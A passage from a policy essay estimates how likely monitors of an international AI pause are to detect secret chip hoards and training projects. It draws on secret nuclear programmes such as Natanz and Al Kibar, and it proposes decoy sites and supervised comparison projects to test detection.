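| Security features in chips | The chip keeps records of what it runs | Almost none, since nobody can check the records |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips | None, since monitors can install them only at sites they know |
| Power meters and other sensors | Monitors compare a site's power use with its declared work | None, for the same reason |
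| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Good if an insider talks |
| Interviews | Monitors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Good if they reach the right people |
| National intelligence | Agencies use agents, hacking and interception | Good, but hard for other countries to check |

Against such a hoard, the six layers are effectively three. If these were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of detecting the project, together they would catch it 88 percent of the time. But all three depend partly on the same project staff, so a project that chooses loyal people, stops them travelling and coaches them before interviews weakens all three. Suppose half of projects do this well, leaving each layer a 20 percent chance against them and an 80 percent chance against the rest. Each layer's average is still 50 percent, but the combined chance of detection falls from 88 to 74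 percent overall, and is only 49 percent against the projects that do this well.

The paper itself explains why the weakest point matters most. It divides the work of verification into four tasks:

- checking that the declared uses of chips are accurate
- checking that those uses follow the rules
- finding hidden uses of declared chips
- finding undeclared clusters

A sensible cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks the monitors do worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for that task. The paper notes that a cheat could also spread small violations over several tasks, which this rule ignores. If monitors had a 95 percent chance of catching a cheat at a declared data centre and a 33 percent chance of finding an undeclared one, the overall chance would be about 33 percent. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost only single-digit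 billions of dollars, and that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. That would be good value for money, but the hardware would do almost nothing to help monitors detect cheating with the remaining 1 percent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* classifies satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to the six layers. That ranking makes sense for declared sites, where images of the roof reveal little about what the chips are doing. Satellites should rank higher for hidden sites. They may be less likely than a good human agent to catch any given project, but they can detect a site's heat even if all its staff are loyal. They can therefore add more to the overall chance of detection than a second strong method that fails for the same reasons as the first.

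The same people also end up judging the evidence from different sources. They have to decide whether a gap in the chip count is a clerical error or part of a secret project, and one mistaken assumption can cause every layer of detection to fail at once. But the sources reinforce each other after the first clue. Satellite analysts can use an insider's tip to decide where to look, and their images can show that the tip is worth following.

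### Three secret nuclear programmes

Secret nuclear programmes offer a way to check these guesses. In the table, a programme starts with the decision to pursue it or the beginning of construction, and it is exposed when outsiders identify it publicly or with confidence.

| Programme | Start | Exposure | Source of exposure | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | A defector and UN-mandated inspections after the Gulf War | Install most of the separators and enrich enough uranium for a bomb |
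| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 | An announcement by an exiled opposition group | Install most of the centrifuges and start production, which began in 2006 |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building, which Israeli intelligence obtained | Load the fuel, run the reactor for perhaps a year and extract the plutonium |

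Iraq's programme used large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, separating out the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned it, and Western analysts didn't expect anyone to revive such an inefficient technique. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha but saw only declared material, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly elsewhere on the site. The war stopped the programme before the monitors understood it. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

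This is the clearest case of one assumption making several sources fail together. A monitor who expects a secret AI project to look like a frontier lab, with the newest chips in one big hall, could make the same mistake about a project that uses old chips inefficiently.

At Al Kibar, American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but couldn't identify it because the Syrians had hidden the reactor's shape behind ordinary-looking walls. Photographs from inside the building then showed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed the site in September 2007, when the reactor was close to starting.

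The three programmes stayed hidden for about 9, 2 and 6 years. Three exposures in 17 years of secret work correspond to a yearly chance of exposure of about 16 percent. The estimate rises to 18 percent with Fordow, where moving from suspicion to confidence took about three years, and falls to 13 percent when Biopreparat's 15 years are also included. At 13 percent a year, monitors would have only a 19 percent chance of finding an AI project that lasted 18 months.

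Monitors of a pause might do better than this, because they would have a chip register and a large cluster uses much more electricity than Fordow would have. But the nuclear record may give too much reassurance about AI, because outsiders exposed each of the three programmes while a slow physical step still remained. Even after the reactor at Al Kibar started, Syria would have needed perhaps another year to make plutonium, plus a plant to extract it. In an AI project the slow physical steps come first, and once 500,000 H100e are ready to start, the yardstick run would take only a month.

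Exposing a programme also doesn't necessarily stop it. The world learned about Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz more than three years before production began, and Iran built it anyway, after a pause for negotiations.

The table's biggest problem is that it leaves out programmes that nobody discovered. Suppose the true yearly chance of exposure is 10 percent, and a historian looks back ten years after a group of programmes began. By then outsiders would have exposed 65 percent of them, after an average of about four years. A historian who knew only about those would calculate a yearly chance of 21 percent, about twice the true figure. A country can also finish its programme, as South Africa did. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and didn't admit to having had them until 1993, although foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since the 1970s.

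The record is also biased in the other direction, because intelligence services often know about a site long before the public does, and some may have known about Natanz before August 2002. With so few cases and two biases of unknown size, a monitor can't tell from the nuclear record whether the right figure is 10 or 25 percent. Either figure makes the 80 or 90 percent that a fast project would require look very ambitious.

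### What shortens or lengthens the warning time

Better algorithms shorten the training stage. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a hoard of chips that would need a year to complete the yardstick run today would need four months next year and about six weeks the year after. The owner could therefore leave the chips in crates, where they use no power, and wait for better algorithms.

Suppose monitors have a 5 percent chance each year of finding chips in storage. If the owner of 40,000 H100e waits two years while efficiency triples annually, the chance of detection before the training run ends falls from 33 to 26 percent, and the chance of detection at least six months before it ends falls from 25 to 13 percent. At a third of the historical pace of progress, waiting hardly changes the total chance of detection, and if efficiency grows by only 20 percent a year, waiting slightly increases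 it. Slowing research therefore removes much of the benefit of waiting, and it also means that a dangerous training run continues to require many chips.

Automated research would shorten the development stage. If AI could do five years of development in one, monitors' chance of finding the project in the last row of the first table would drop from 78 to 46 percent. The project would also need fewer people. If that halved the yearly chance of detection while the chips ran, the overall chance would fall further, to 32 percent.

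AI could help the monitors too. Image classifiers could check every new satellite picture of a country, and other programs could search customs and company records for unusual combinations of purchases. Suppose this raised the yearly chance of detection during building from 30 to 50 percent. The chance of finding a project that diverted its chips after the agreement would then rise from 61 to 80 percent. For chips hidden beforehand, the improvement would be smaller, from 33 to 43 percent, because the project buys less and builds for a shorter time. To find these hoards, monitors would gain more from AI that compared old sales records or found patterns in power use. States might respond by giving monitors less data, since better analysis picks up more unrelated secrets, as War on the Rocks warns.

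Chip failures lengthen the warning time a little. But if 10 percent of the hoarded chips fail each year and efficiency grows by 44 percent, the training run still gets about 23 percent shorter each year.

Governments have the most direct control over their own response time. If they could act one month after a discovery instead of six, their chance of finding the 500,000-chip project in time would rise from 3 to 16 percent, even without better satellites or spies. To act that quickly, they would need to agree in advance on what evidence justifies an inspection and what happens to the chips during it. Acting within a month would also leave them less time to discover that a suspected site is harmless, such as a cold store.

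*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that, as chips and algorithms improve, verification will eventually stop being able to prevent violations that use a given amount of compute or reach a given level of capability. It describes verification as a way to gain time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. If that takes longer than expected, governments could slow chip production and perhaps restrict the most compute-intensive research. Plan A needs detection to work only until about 2040, but a permanent halt would have to rely on those restrictions indefinitely.

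### A supervised comparison project

All these estimates depend on how quickly a secret team could make progress and how likely monitors are to notice it, and both are unknown. A supervised comparison project, like the "shadow" project that MIRI discusses, would test the speed of progress. If its team reached a worrying capability in three years, monitors would know that a search likely to take five years was too slow.

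Such a project would be most useful late in a long pause. After 15 years, many experts with frontier experience will have retired or moved to other fields, and a monitor might not know whether to search for clusters of 100,000 chips or 1,000.

A single project would be a poor measurement, though. Research depends on luck and a few good ideas, so a cheat might succeed where the government's team failed. If the team succeeded, a cheat could probably do the same. A government would need several teams to learn much from failure, and each would be another source of dangerous knowledge. The staff would be ideal recruits for a real secret project, and anyone who stole a team's model would save years of work.

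MIRI also makes the more basic objection that governments probably wouldn't want a halt if international authorities could safely supervise work toward superintelligence. They could instead agree on worldwide safety rules and let development continue under supervision. MIRI thinks that approach carries a substantial risk of losing control of the AI, though a smaller one than today's race. A comparison project that went as far as building superintelligence would run the same risk, which the agreement is meant to avoid.

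Monitors can get much of the information without going that far. To estimate how fast algorithms are improving, a supervised team could take a result that once required 10²² FLOP and measure each year how little computation is needed to reproduce it. A run of 10²² FLOP is at the bottom of the range that the MIRI draft would put under inspection, and thousands of times smaller than the yardstick run. The team would have to keep its methods secret, and it might miss improvements that appear only at large scale. But if the required computation had fallen by two thirds in a year, monitors would know that their limits were quickly going out of date.

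Testing how well monitors can find a hidden site is safer still, because it requires no AI research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat proposed monitoring systems. Each government could set up a few decoys, such as old factories full of electric heaters that draw as much power as a cluster. It could give the locations to a neutral body in a sealed envelope so that a discovery wouldn't cause a crisis. The heaters would test detection through satellites and electricity records, but not through leaks from staff or evidence of chip sales.

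Ten decoys would give only a rough estimate of the chance of detection. If monitors found three within a year, the true chance of finding one in that time could be between 7 and 65 percent. With about 80 decoys, they could measure it to within 10 percentage points. That would be expensive, but it would cost far less than the chips in a hoard of 40,000 H100e. A full comparison project would be hard to justify before governments had tried these cheaper tests. If they did run one, they should decide beforehand which capability would lead them to stop it.
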